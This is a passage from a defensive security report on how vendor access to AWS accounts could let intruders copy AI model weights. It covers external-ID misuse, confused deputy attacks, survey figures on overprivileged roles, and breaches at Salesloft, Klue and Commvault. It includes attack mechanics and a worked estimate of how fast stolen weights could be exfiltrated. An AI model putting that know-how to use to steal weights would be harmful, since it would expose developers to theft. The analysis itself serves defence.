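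When a developer switches a bucket's default encryption to a customer-managed key, the checkpoints already in the bucket keep their previous encryption until the developer copies them again. Encrypting files twice doesn't necessarily add a second access check. S3's dual-layer option uses a KMS key for the first layer and a key that S3 manages for the second, so a role that can use the KMS key needs no permission for the second key.

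S3 also lets a customer supply its own key with each request, which would exclude a vendor without the key. Since April 2026, AWS has turned this option off by default in new buckets.

### How long a copy would take

Suppose a developer keeps the finished weights of a one-trillion-parameter model in an ordinary S3 bucket with default encryption. Its cost management vendor has a role with ReadOnlyAccess in the same account. The role's trust policy requires an external ID, and an organisation-wide rule denies S3 access to outsiders. An intruder then takes control of the part of the vendor's system that makes AssumeRole requests.

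All five conditions hold. The vendor's system supplies the trusted identity, the ARN and the external ID. ReadOnlyAccess allows the role to open the file, S3 decrypts it, and the organisation-wide rule doesn't apply because the role belongs to the organisation.

Each parameter is a number, and developers often store it in two bytes. One trillion parameters therefore take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries 10 billion bits each second:

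16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

At 1 Gbit/s the copy takes ten times as long, about 4.4 hours.

In a default one-hour session, the intruder could copy the model twice at 10 Gbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, one copy would take five sessions, so the intruder would have to renew the credentials four times. Even shortening sessions to the 15-minute minimum wouldn't prevent the theft, because the intruder could renew the session or finish within it at about 18 Gbit/s.

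Praetorian is concerned that, after a breach, a vendor might decide it needn't tell its customers because the sessions expired after an hour, without realising that the intruder could have kept renewing them.

The actual time could be shorter, because developers usually split large models into many files that several machines can download at once, and many cloud machines have connections faster than 10 Gbit/s. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the time. Copying a checkpoint from the middle of training could take longer, because it also contains data needed to resume training and can be several times larger than the weights alone. A thief who only wants to run the model can leave that data out.

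At 10 Gbit/s, the developer would have less than half an hour to notice the download, decide that it isn't the vendor's normal activity and cut off the role. AWS can take a few minutes to apply that change. A developer that relies on detection would need an alert that fires on the first unusual read and somebody ready to act on it at any hour.

If the developer in this example had encrypted the files with a customer-managed key that the vendor role couldn't use, AWS would have refused the first request. Removing the external ID or adding a stricter limit on outgoing traffic would have changed nothing.

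### Credentials that lead further

A role that can't open a weight store may still be able to read a credential that leads to one. Besides Parameter Store, companies leave credentials in machine start-up instructions, source code and overly detailed program logs. A vendor role with broad read access may cover several of these places. An intruder who finds a password or long-lived key there can use it with whatever permissions it carries.

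If the credential belongs to an engineer or a training system that is supposed to read the weights, a customer-managed key would offer no protection, because its policy allows that identity to decrypt them. The intruder no longer needs the vendor role, so deleting that role would not end their access. A rule that accepts that identity only from the company's own networks could still stop them.

Some credentials give access to systems outside AWS. For example, a key for an experiment tracker might let the intruder download checkpoints that the training script uploaded there. The developer's AWS policies don't apply to those copies.

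This route is harder to check for than a direct read, because policies show which settings and logs a role can read but not whether anyone has left a password in them. The developer has to search the settings and logs themselves, and the result is out of date as soon as someone adds a setting.

Monitoring vendors need particular care because they often keep copies of their customers' logs in their own accounts. If a program has written a password to a log, an intruder at the vendor may be able to find it in the vendor's copy without using the vendor role. The customer then has to replace the password, because removing the role does not delete that copy.

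## Tests of whether vendors enforce external IDs

If a vendor mishandles external IDs, an attacker may be able to misuse its access without breaking into the vendor, by signing up as a customer and carrying out a confused deputy attack. deGraaf (2019), in *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId*, warned that developers widely misunderstood the ID, leaving large numbers of applications vulnerable, but gave no count; Praetorian published one six months later.

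### Praetorian's test of 90 vendors

Praetorian published its results on 12 June 2020. It found many of the vendors during client work, using an open-source tool that shows which outside accounts a customer trusts. The vendors ranged from start-ups to billion-dollar companies, and most sold cloud security. The percentages exclude vendors that offered only long-lived keys, because those vendors don't use external IDs.

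The test followed the steps a customer takes to connect an AWS account:

1. The tester looked at whether the vendor's website let a customer type in or change the external ID.
2. If the website showed a fixed ID, the tester altered the value in the request sent to the vendor's server, to see whether the server accepted it.
3. If either change worked, the tester opened a second account with the same vendor and checked whether some other safeguard kept one customer out of another's AWS account.

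Praetorian found that 37% of the vendors had made mistakes in their websites. Some did not understand the ID's purpose. Others locked the ID on the form for adding an account but let users change it on the form for editing one. A further 15% showed a fixed ID, but their servers accepted a changed one. Users can alter what their browsers send, so locking the field gives no protection unless the server ignores the submitted ID and uses the one it issued.

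Together the two groups make up 52% of the 90 vendors, or about 47. Praetorian calls both groups vulnerable, which suggests that the figures exclude vendors whose other safeguards worked.

The common safeguard was to refuse any AWS account number that another customer had already connected. This blocks the attack while that customer remains connected. But the customer may let a trial lapse, or remove the account on the vendor's website and forget to delete the role in AWS, which the vendor can't do for them. Someone else can then register the account number, and the old role still trusts the vendor. Praetorian also describes a less likely route, in which an attacker frees the number through a flaw in the vendor's page for removing accounts. Deleting the role closes both gaps for a product the developer no longer uses.

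Praetorian tried to contact every vulnerable vendor, worked with AWS and CERT's vulnerability coordinators, and withheld the vendors' names to give them time to fix the problem. A developer therefore can't look up whether one of its vendors failed. Many vendors may have fixed the problem since, and the sample wasn't random, so the 52% rate for this group in 2020 is a poor guide to the current rate.

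### How the failures differ

In every version of the attack, the dishonest customer needs the ARN of the honest customer's role, which consists mainly of an account number and a role name. Both appear in documentation and screenshots, and some vendors suggest the same role name to all their customers. The failures differ in what else the attacker needs and in whether an honest customer could notice the problem.

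| Failure | What the attacker needs besides the ARN | How an honest customer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor uses no external ID | Nothing | The set-up instructions don't mention one |
| The vendor gives every customer the same ID | Nothing, because the attacker gets the same ID | The ID appears in public instructions, or a second sign-up produces it again |
| The customer chooses or edits the ID | The honest customer's ID | The website accepts a typed value |
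| The vendor issues a random ID, but its server accepts a replacement | The honest customer's ID | It probably can't without testing the vendor's server, which needs the vendor's permission |
| The vendor issues a random ID but never tests whether the role requires it | Nothing, if the honest customer left the condition out | The vendor accepts a test role that lacks the condition |

Random IDs make the attack much harder even when the vendor's server accepts replacements, because nobody can guess one. The attacker has to find the ID in the role's settings or in CloudTrail logs. Other vendors may be able to see it there, since security scanners often need to view roles. If customers choose their own IDs, some will choose obvious ones. None of the websites Praetorian examined limited the number of attempts.

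Vendors had a commercial reason to let customers choose. Praetorian reports that companies with more than 50 AWS accounts wanted to use one ID for all of them. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*, which the security vendor DisruptOps wrote a month after the study, says that its customers had asked for the same freedom so they could automate set-up. (DisruptOps later became part of FireMon.)

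Sharing an external ID across accounts weakens the separation between them. Suppose an AI developer uses one ID and one role name for a monitoring vendor in both its poorly guarded test account and the account that holds its model weights. Someone who learns the ID from the test account can try it against the weights account through the vendor, if the vendor lets customers supply their own IDs. AWS now recommends one ID per account. FireMon's product already worked that way in 2020, whereas Trend Micro's *Manage an AWS account external ID* describes a product that uses one ID for all of a customer's accounts.

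The last failure in the table starts with a mistake by the customer, but the vendor is well placed to catch it. In 2020, FireMon relied on a template that set the condition correctly and planned to add a test that the condition was still in place.

### Why severity depends on the product

A successful attacker connects the vendor's product to someone else's account, but normally sees only what the product shows its users. The role's permissions therefore matter less here than when an intruder controls the vendor's systems.

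A cost management vendor might have ReadOnlyAccess to an account that contains model weights. A dishonest customer of that vendor would see charts and lists of machines but could not open the weights, because the product has no feature for opening files. A data platform might have a much narrower role that covers a single bucket. If that bucket contains checkpoints, a dishonest customer of the platform could open them, because the platform is built to open files for its users.

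Praetorian rates the flaw as low to medium risk in a product that reads only descriptions and billing data, and as probably critical in one that reads or writes S3 files. The worst cases are products that can change the customer's account, such as scanners that repair faults automatically, because some of these have administrator rights. Praetorian warns that flaws in data analytics or backup products could expose or corrupt all of a customer's data.

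A low rating can be misleading if another flaw in the vendor's website lets the attacker past the dashboard, or if the vendor runs its own product on the AWS account that hosts its service. In the second case, a dishonest customer could attack the vendor as if it were just another customer. If the product displays CloudTrail logs, an ordinarily harmless function, the attacker could use them to read the role ARNs and external IDs of all the vendor's customers.

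Datadog's *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024) warns that a vendor running its product in the management account of its own AWS organisation risks letting customers use the product against the vendor's other accounts. The guide also advises vendors to turn away customers who attach obviously excessive policies, and its sample code rejects ReadOnlyAccess. Turning away such policies would protect weights in both a confused deputy attack and a breach, but the guide doesn't record how many vendors do this.

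### Whether the external ID should be a secret

AWS does not consider the external ID a secret and allows it to be a customer number. Praetorian, however, wants vendors to protect it like a private key by keeping it out of their logs and no longer displaying it once the connection works. Praetorian also asks AWS to stop logging it in plain text.

deGraaf explains when each position is right. Suppose the vendor never uses the same ID for two customers and always knows which customer is making a request. For a dishonest customer to reach an honest customer's role, the vendor would have to mistake one for the other or use the same ID for both, and it does neither. In any other case the vendor sends the wrong ID and AWS refuses. Knowing the honest customer's ID doesn't help, because the attacker has nowhere to enter it.

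If the vendor lets customers supply the ID, this reasoning fails, and the attacker is kept out only if the ID stays secret. deGraaf advises against relying on that, because the ID appears in plain text in trust policies and in requests to AWS.

AWS is therefore right about vendors that follow its instructions, and Praetorian's advice adds a second defence for those that don't. Praetorian had good reason to want one, since it found that about half the vendors didn't follow the instructions. But a vendor that can't stop customers from changing IDs should fix that first, because hiding the IDs leaves the flaw in place.

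Customers usually can't tell whether a vendor's server accepts a replacement external ID, so it makes sense for them to insist on a random ID and keep it out of public documents, even if AWS is right that a well-built product doesn't need these precautions.

### Roles or shared keys

The disagreement about secrecy is part of a larger one about whether a vendor should have an IAM role at all. AWS strongly recommends roles over the older method of giving the vendor an IAM user's long-lived key.

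Praetorian quotes AWS's case for roles from a 2016 post, which is that the vendor has no key to store, the temporary credentials expire, and only someone with an identity in the vendor's account can request them. Datadog says leaked long-lived keys are the most common cause of security incidents on AWS. Evans, in *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong*, published by the security training organisation SANS, says long-lived keys often end up in source code and companies rarely retire them, and cites a 2023 Datadog report in which more than half of AWS access keys were over a year old.

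Praetorian thinks AWS makes the choice between access keys and roles look too easy. A customer that hands over a key shows that it controls the account, since a stranger wouldn't have the key. A role ARN doesn't show this, so the vendor also needs an external ID, and Praetorian found that many vendors handled external IDs incorrectly. When they do, the ARN and ID together work much like a key that nobody ever replaces. Vendors that serve Google Cloud or Azure customers may need a safe place to store keys anyway.

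Praetorian also suggests that the awkwardness of keys may be better for customers after a breach. If an intruder reaches a vendor's store of customer keys, the vendor has to ask every customer to replace theirs, so every customer learns about the breach. Roles don't force a vendor to give that notice.

Praetorian prefers to combine keys with roles. The customer gives the vendor a key that can only be used to take on a role, and the role's trust policy accepts requests only from the vendor's own network. A thief who copied the key could not use it from anywhere else.

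FireMon accepted most of Praetorian's findings but rejected its view of keys, because FireMon was trying to remove every long-lived credential from its own systems. For a developer worried about model weights, FireMon's position seems stronger. A stolen key that can read a weight store keeps working after the vendor has removed the intruder, and each customer has to replace its own key. With a role, the intruder needs continuing control of an identity in the vendor's account. A developer can also require the notice Praetorian wants in the contract, although a vendor may be slower to honour a contract than to deal with many stolen keys.

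Praetorian's 2020 test can't settle the question because it excluded vendors that used only keys. It shows how often vendors mishandled roles, but there is no matching figure for keys.

Vendors have also gained other ways to connect since then. Praetorian wrote that Google Cloud and Azure always relied on keys for this kind of access. According to Microsoft's *Authentication architecture for AWS connectors*, its security product Defender for Cloud now reaches AWS accounts without a stored key. Microsoft's identity service issues a signed token, and AWS exchanges it for temporary credentials. Evans recommends this method, called federation or workload identity, over long-lived keys. Federation still needs a way to show which customer the vendor is acting for.

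### Flaws that researchers have found since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the 90-vendor test, so there is no later failure rate to set beside the 52%. The evidence since then consists of individual flaws, a review of vendors' documentation and vendors' descriptions of their own safeguards. (Researchers have measured how many customer roles lack an external ID, but that is a different question.)

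AWS has made this kind of mistake too. In November 2022, Datadog disclosed a way to make AppSync, an AWS service for building interfaces to data, take on roles in other customers' accounts. AWS fixed the flaw and found no affected customers.

The best-documented case at a vendor concerns Microsoft's Defender for Cloud. Evans and a colleague, Eric Johnson, reported it on 7 February 2024. *Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (2024), an entry in a vulnerability database, traces it to a flawed template that Microsoft had published for connecting AWS accounts. Outsiders could have seen Defender's security findings about the accounts of customers who used the template. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty, but according to the entry, few customers deployed the template and exposure required unusual circumstances. The attack would have revealed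 weaknesses in an account but not the files stored there, as one would expect with a security scanner.

Defender connects by federation, where the external ID doesn't apply. Evans explains that the customer's trust policy has to check something else, such as a session name that identifies the customer. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reviewed the documentation of more than twenty vendors that connect to AWS this way and found that they use different fields to identify the customer. Some of the values look random but are the same for everybody, such as a 32-character string that the infrastructure company env0 gives to all its customers. A customer that saw this string in its trust policy might think the policy was already specific to its account and omit the condition that identifies it, repeating the old mistake of relying on one value for every customer. Wiz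 did not test the vendors, so its review gives no failure rate.

Wiz also describes a case where the cloud provider largely solved the problem. In 2023 several groups of researchers found AWS roles that any user of GitHub, the code-hosting service, could take on, because the customers had left out the condition naming their own project. AWS now refuses to create a trust policy without that condition. It still asks vendors to test for roles that work without an external ID, which implies that it accepts trust policies that don't require one for ordinary vendor roles. Praetorian later reported that Alibaba Cloud had no external ID feature, which Alibaba Cloud has since added.

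Some vendors describe safeguards that match the advice. Trend Micro recommends that customers replace IDs they chose themselves with ones its product generates, though the old ones still work. Aqua, a cloud security company, says it accepts only random IDs it has generated, and that a connection fails if the customer submits a different one. These are the vendors' own accounts, and a server that accepted altered requests would look the same from the outside.

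Praetorian advises customers to test the connection process themselves. A developer can do part of this safely in an empty AWS account by creating a role without the external ID condition, trying to connect it and seeing whether the vendor refuses. If the vendor accepts the role, it isn't making the check that AWS recommends, and the developer has to make sure every real role it gives that vendor has the condition. Datadog advises vendors to repeat the check on a schedule, because an engineer may remove the condition long after the first connection.

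## Measurements of vendor roles in customers' accounts

Tests of vendors show how a product handles external IDs, but what a vendor role can read depends on settings in the customer's account. Three cloud security vendors have examined those settings across many organisations, using the access those organisations had given their products. Each company therefore belonged to the group of vendors it was studying.

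Figures from Tenable, Datadog and Wiz differ mostly because the companies counted different things. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations let outside accounts use dangerously broad permissions. The nearest figure in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) is 10%. Wiz's figure is in the title of *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access to all their cloud data*.

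### Organisations with risky outside access

Tenable gathered the newest data from several public clouds between April and October 2025 and published its results on 19 February 2026. Tenable (2026) says the data come from "diverse public cloud and enterprise environments" but doesn't say how many organisations they cover.

In 53% of organisations, at least one outside account can take on "highly risky, excessive permissions". In 14% of organisations, about a quarter of that group, outside accounts can reach more than 75% of the organisation's cloud resources.

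Tenable includes partners, suppliers and contractors among these outsiders, so a consulting firm with an administrator role counts the same as a cost management product. The share of organisations that give a software vendor this much access is therefore at most 53% on Tenable's measure, and probably lower.

Tenable may also miss some roles that matter to an AI developer. Tenable (2026) seems to use "critical" for permissions that give administrator rights or a way to obtain them, because it describes a group of unused identities in both ways and gives the same figure for each. A thief needs much less access to copy weights. The ReadOnlyAccess policy is often enough, and Tenable might not rate a role with that policy as critical.

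The 75% figure is also hard to apply to weights, because every resource counts equally toward it. A developer might have tens of thousands of machines, databases and small programs, but keep its finished weights in two buckets. An outside account could reach 80% of the resources without reaching either bucket, and access to only those two would barely change the percentage.

### Roles per organisation

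Datadog collected its data in September 2024 from a sample of thousands of organisations that use its monitoring, log or security products. The sample covers AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, but Datadog counted vendor roles only on AWS, by looking for roles whose trust policy names an account on a list of known AWS accounts. It added some vendors missing from the list and apparently left out consulting companies, which makes its count narrower than Tenable's.

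Organisations had an average of 10.2 vendor roles from 2.4 vendors. The medians were 3 roles and 2 vendors, so a minority of organisations with very many roles must have raised the average. Roles outnumber vendors because each role belongs to one account. A company that connects a monitoring product to ten accounts usually creates ten roles for it. A large AI developer with many accounts could easily have more than three roles.

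Datadog found that 10% of the vendor integrations were "dangerously overprivileged", meaning that the vendor could read all the data in the account or take the account over. It also found that 2% of the roles did not require an external ID. Datadog seems to use "integrations" and "roles" to mean the same thing.

How useful the 10% is for judging the risk to weights depends on what "all data" means, which Datadog doesn't define for vendor roles. Elsewhere in the same study, Datadog counts a machine's role as having excessive data access if it can list and open files in every bucket, has similarly broad access to certain databases or disk snapshots, or has one of the listed AWS managed policies, which include ReadOnlyAccess.

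If Datadog used the same definition for vendors, it would not count a data platform that can read only one bucket as overprivileged, even if that bucket held all the developer's checkpoints. Some roles in the 10% could not read weights that the developer had encrypted with a customer-managed key, because the definition doesn't require permission to decrypt. The definition also covers roles that can read all of an account's databases but none of its files. The share of roles that could read a weight store might therefore be above or below 10%.

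The method misses vendors that hold a long-lived key or reach a bucket through the bucket's own policy, because they have no role to count. It also misses a role that trusts a small vendor's account if nobody has put that account on the list.

Datadog seems to have covered vendor roles again in its 2025 edition, but the four summaries cited here give no figures for them. Project Awesome, an online directory, lists overprivileged third-party roles among the persistent problems that the study highlights. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, lists six main findings, none of them about vendor roles. The announcement by Datadog (2025) has no figure, and in a version for Australia and New Zealand, KBI.Media's *Datadog’s 2025 State of Cloud Security Report Reveals Increased Data Perimeters Adoption* (2025), a Datadog executive mentions "the potential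 of overprivileged third-party integrations". Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), from November, covers long-lived keys, malicious software packages and data perimeters but doesn't count vendor roles. These sources therefore don't show whether things have improved since the 2024 figures, which are now more than two years old.

### Vendors' default permissions

Wiz's study covers more than 1,300 AWS accounts and over 40 of the most popular vendors. It is undated but probably from early 2021, because it describes the SolarWinds attack and a breach at the e-mail security company Mimecast as recent, and these became public in December 2020 and January 2021.

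Wiz rated each vendor on the default permissions it saw in several customers' accounts, to avoid blaming the vendor for one customer's mistakes. It then worked out each role's effective access, which is what the role can do once every applicable rule is taken into account. The calculation covered denials, conditions, organisation-wide limits and ways a role could give itself further permissions.

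Wiz found that 82% of organisations gave vendors wide read access, and that 25% of the vendors asked for ReadOnlyAccess. The average organisation had 5.2 vendors with roles, and 4% of organisations had none.

It also found that 76% of organisations had at least one vendor that could take over the whole account. Over 10% of vendors requested `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which lets its holder add permissions to roles. One was Spot, which manages customers' cloud machines and asked for more than 100 permissions by default. If nothing restricts which roles the action covers, a vendor role that has it can give itself permission to open the weights bucket. Even a customer-managed key that only named roles can use may not keep an intruder out, because someone who controls the account can usually gain control of one of those roles. A service control policy would still apply, since the organisation sets it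 from outside the account.

A product like Spot needs to create machines and assign roles to them, but Wiz objected to the lack of limits on which roles it could assign. The customer could tag the roles that Spot is meant to manage and restrict the action to those. Spot published instructions for narrowing its policy, but Wiz found that most customers had left the default in place.

Wiz found the same thing with New Relic, a monitoring vendor that recommended ReadOnlyAccess because it was easy to set up. Most customers kept ReadOnlyAccess, although New Relic's documentation explained in detail how to restrict the role. Wiz concluded from that documentation that the product needed only descriptions of resources.

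Rating vendors by their default permissions can still misclassify individual customers. A customer that had removed New Relic's right to open files would presumably still count among the 82%, while one that had added broad permissions to a narrow default would not. The defaults are also about five years old, and vendors may have changed them since.

The number of companies in the study is unclear. Wiz reports a sample of 1,300 accounts but gives most of its results as percentages of organisations, and one organisation may have dozens of accounts. The 82% figure could be based on a few hundred companies or fewer.

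### Shares of roles, vendors and organisations

The table puts the main findings side by side. Tenable and Wiz mostly counted organisations with at least one problem, while Datadog counted roles.

| Study | Date of the data | Unit | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | April to October 2025 | Organisations | An outside account can take on critical excessive permissions | 53% |
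| Datadog | September 2024 | Vendor roles | The vendor can read all data or take over the account | 10% |
| Datadog | September 2024 | Vendor roles | The trust policy doesn't require an external ID | 2% |
| Wiz | Probably early 2021 | Organisations | Vendors have wide read access by default | 82% |
| Wiz | Probably early 2021 | Organisations | A vendor can take over the account by default | 76% |
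| Wiz | Probably early 2021 | Vendors | The vendor requests ReadOnlyAccess | 25% |

An organisation falls within Tenable's 53% or Wiz's 82% if even one outsider has too much access. The share of organisations with this problem is therefore usually much higher than the share of roles or vendors with too much access.

Wiz's own figures show the effect. Suppose an organisation has five vendors, close to Wiz's average, and each has a 25% chance of being one that requests ReadOnlyAccess. The chance that at least one of them does is one minus the chance that none does:

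1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

That is already close to 82%, and other policies can also give wide read access. The two percentages could easily describe the same set of accounts. (The calculation is rough, since organisations don't all have five vendors and popular vendors appear more often than others.)

Datadog's 10% can be converted in the same way. If each role has a 10% chance of being overprivileged, and the roles are independent of one another, then:

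- an organisation with 3 roles has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of at least one overprivileged role
- an organisation with 10 roles has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance

Tenable's 53% falls between these two results, so it doesn't contradict them, but it isn't strong confirmation because Tenable included contractors and clouds other than AWS.

An organisation's roles are probably not independent, because a company usually creates all its roles for one vendor from the same template. If the role in one account is overprivileged, the roles in the other accounts probably are too. Datadog's averages work out at about four roles per vendor. If an organisation's ten roles come from two vendors, and each vendor's roles are identical, the chance that at least one is overprivileged is 1 − 0.9² = 19% instead of 65%. The same engineers may also have approved every vendor and been equally careful or careless with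 each. The true figure for an organisation with ten roles is therefore probably between 19% and 65%.

Overprivileged roles therefore affect fewer organisations than the independent calculation implies, but the affected organisations tend to have them in several accounts. A developer that finds one has good reason to check the same vendor's roles in its other accounts.

For model weights, the chance of a problem in one particular account may matter more than the chance of one somewhere in the organisation. Suppose a developer has ten accounts, each with one vendor role, and keeps its weights in one of them. On Datadog's figure, the role in that account has a 10% chance of being overprivileged. The 65% chance that at least one of the ten roles is overprivileged applies to the weights only if all ten can reach them, for example because a team has shared the bucket with the whole organisation.

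The studies in the table differ too much to show a trend. Tenable's later figure of 53% is lower than Wiz's 76%, and both seem to concern something close to administrator access. But Wiz rated vendors' defaults on AWS, whereas Tenable looked at several clouds and a wider set of third parties, and the two companies studied different organisations. The number of vendors per organisation also differs, at 5.2 in Wiz's study and 2.4 in Datadog's, perhaps because Wiz had larger customers or recognised more vendors.

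### Why 2% of roles and half of vendors can both be right

Datadog checked whether customers' trust policies require an external ID and found that only 2% of vendor roles lack one. In 2020, Praetorian tested whether vendors' websites let a customer choose or change the ID that the vendor sends, and found that about half the vendors mishandled it. These results are compatible because the companies checked different ends of the connection.

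Suppose each of a vendor's 1,000 customers types an ID of its own choice into the vendor's website, and the vendor's template puts that ID into the customer's trust policy. All 1,000 roles would then require an ID. Datadog would find nothing wrong with them, but Praetorian would count the vendor as a failure if it had no other safeguard.

Praetorian also counted each vendor once, while a vendor with thousands of customers contributes thousands of roles to Datadog's figure. If large vendors handle external IDs better than small ones, the share of bad roles will be lower than the share of bad vendors. Some vendors probably also fixed their websites or templates in the four years between the two studies.

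The 2% may be slightly too low even as a measure of customers' settings. Datadog accepted any condition that compares the external ID using one of three operators. One of these, StringLike, allows asterisks as wildcards, so a trust policy that accepts any ID could pass the check. Datadog also didn't test whether a vendor had given two customers the same ID.

The 2% figure applies to each role, and many organisations have several. Again assuming independence, an organisation with 3 roles has a 6% chance of having at least one without an external ID, and one with 10 roles has an 18% chance. An attacker could use such a role only if the vendor had failed to reject it.

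A developer that finds the condition in all its trust policies has done its part but still doesn't know whether the vendor does the rest. Neither figure measures the risk from a breach of the vendor.

### Vendors measuring their own customers

All three companies sell products for the problem they measured, which gives them a reason to choose definitions that produce large numbers. Tenable recommends its own cloud security product as the remedy, and Wiz ends by describing its product and offering a free scan. *IAM role with administrator privileges can be assumed by a third party* describes a rule in Datadog's product that flags some of the most dangerous vendor roles.

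The word "unknowingly" in Wiz's title is based on customers' reactions to their results. Over 90% of the security teams said they had not known that a vendor had such critical permissions, but Wiz doesn't say how many teams it asked. The teams may well have been surprised, but their answers are weaker evidence than Wiz's analysis of the permissions themselves.

The companies also have an incentive in the other direction, because their own products need vendor roles. A study that frightened customers away from all vendors would hurt Datadog, which wants access to as many accounts as possible. Datadog's percentages are the lowest of the three, but mostly because it counted roles.

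Whether a company counts its own roles can change its results considerably. Most organisations in Datadog's count had presumably given Datadog a role, and Datadog doesn't mention excluding those roles when it describes its method. If half of the roles it counted were its own, and none of those was overprivileged or lacked an external ID, the overprivileged rate among other vendors' roles would be 20% instead of 10%, and the share without an external ID would be 4% instead of 2%. Wiz seems to have excluded itself, since it reports that 4% of organisations had no vendors, even though it must have had some access to examine them.

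The samples contain few, if any, organisations that buy no outside security or monitoring software, which probably raises the average number of vendors. The effect on the share of overprivileged roles is harder to guess, because a company that pays for security scanning may be more careful than most, or may have bought it because its permissions were already poorly managed.

Datadog's figures are the best basis for estimating how many vendor roles are badly configured, because Datadog explains how it identified the roles and what it counted as a missing external ID. Tenable's figures are more recent but less specific to vendors. Wiz's percentages are the oldest, but its observation that customers keep the default permissions is useful because the other two companies don't cover this.

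None of the three studies gives separate figures for AI developers. Tenable's AI figures describe ordinary companies that use AI services and software. For example, Tenable found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that AWS's own AI services could take on, which is a different problem from access by an outside vendor. A leading AI developer could do better or worse than the averages, because it may have a larger security team than the typical company in these samples but also many more accounts and vendors. It can find out by running Datadog's count on its own accounts, which requires little more than its trust policies and a list of vendors' account numbers.

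## Vendor breaches that reached customers' cloud data

The studies by Datadog, Tenable and Wiz counted what vendors could read. Evidence that intruders have used that kind of access comes from what companies, government agencies and journalists publish after a breach. Four cases from 2025 and 2026, at the vendors Salesloft, Commvault, Anodot and Klue, have enough public detail to compare. Each vendor held credentials for its customers' accounts on other companies' systems, and intruders obtained or may have obtained some of those credentials.

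None of the four breaches is known to have involved a cross-account role, the kind of role AWS recommends for vendors. They are still relevant to such roles because an attack through one would begin the same way, with an intruder getting into the vendor and then using the trust that customers have placed in it.

### Login tokens at Salesloft and Klue

A login token is a string that one service issues so that another can connect to it without a password. Most come from OAuth, a standard that lets people give an outside application access to their data without sharing their login details. The vendor often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without the customer doing anything. A refresh token is therefore a form of standing access, but unlike permission to take on a role, it is a string in the vendor's systems that a thief may be able to copy and use from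 another machine.

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chatbot named Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of clients, sales and support cases. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens, rather than a flaw in Salesforce, to copy data from hundreds of these customers' Salesforce systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). On 9 August the group also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Salesloft later said that the security company Mandiant had traced the theft to an intruder who used Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then took the tokens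 from Drift's AWS environment.

On 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, Salesloft published a notice asking customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. The notice did not mention that anyone had stolen them, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Customers who followed the instructions would have closed the gap, but would have had no reason to check what data had already been taken until Google's warning on 26 August.

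The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that the intruders searched the stolen data for credentials, including AWS access keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council reports that they also harvested such credentials. Passwords end up in sales systems because people paste them into support cases.

The stolen credentials are probably the most worrying part of the case for an AI developer. Drift, a chatbot connected to sales systems, would not appear on the developer's list of vendors that can read its model weights. But if an engineer once sent a long-lived AWS key to the support desk of a supplier that used Drift, the key may have been in the stolen records, and a thief could use it without any vendor role. Google said break-ins using these credentials could follow, but the published accounts don't establish that any did.

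Ten months later, intruders did much the same to Klue, which sells information about business competitors. Its Battlecards product connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, and Klue also held tokens for services such as Slack, Google Drive and the call-recording service Gong.

The intruder used a GitHub personal access token, a long-lived key to Klue's source code. Klue had given the key to a third party in 2022 for a limited pilot and left it working after abandoning the project. NHIMG, a group that studies machine credentials and has compiled the accounts of Klue, its customers and several security companies, considers the failure to revoke the key the root cause. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), the intruder used the key on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that ran customers' connections, and the new code collected their tokens. CrowdStrike, the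 security company that investigated, could not determine how the intruder got the key.

The intruder then queried customers' Salesforce systems directly, posing as Klue's product. The security company ReliaQuest saw almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes at one customer and more than six hours of copying at another. Obsidian Security, which analysed several victims' systems, put the largest theft at about 13.9 million records.

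Each customer's losses depended on what it had connected to Klue. Huntress, a security company, lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords, payment details or engineering data, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). Many other victims also sell security products, including LastPass, Recorded Future, Tanium and BeyondTrust. Their own defences did little to keep the intruder out, because the intruder broke into Klue and used valid tokens.

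Detection was much faster than in the Drift case. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* dates the earliest suspicious activity to 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, and Klue disabled the affected systems the same morning. (FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, credits Klue with the discovery in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), but Klue credits Salesforce. NHIMG reports that ReliaQuest also alerted Klue.) Klue sent customers a general alert on 13 June but did not identify those affected by the theft. Some Huntress staff received an extortion e-mail three days later.

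### Application secrets at Commvault

Commvault sells backup software. Its Metallic service, which runs on Azure, backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data, such as e-mail and documents. To do this, Commvault held application secrets, which its software used like passwords to sign in. On 20 February 2025, Microsoft told Commvault about unauthorised activity in Commvault's Azure environment by a suspected nation-state group. Commvault said in its *Notice* (2025), first published on 7 March, that the intruder had exploited a previously unknown flaw and that the access had affected a "handful of customers". In a later update, Commvault said the intruder might have obtained some of the credentials customers used for Microsoft 365.

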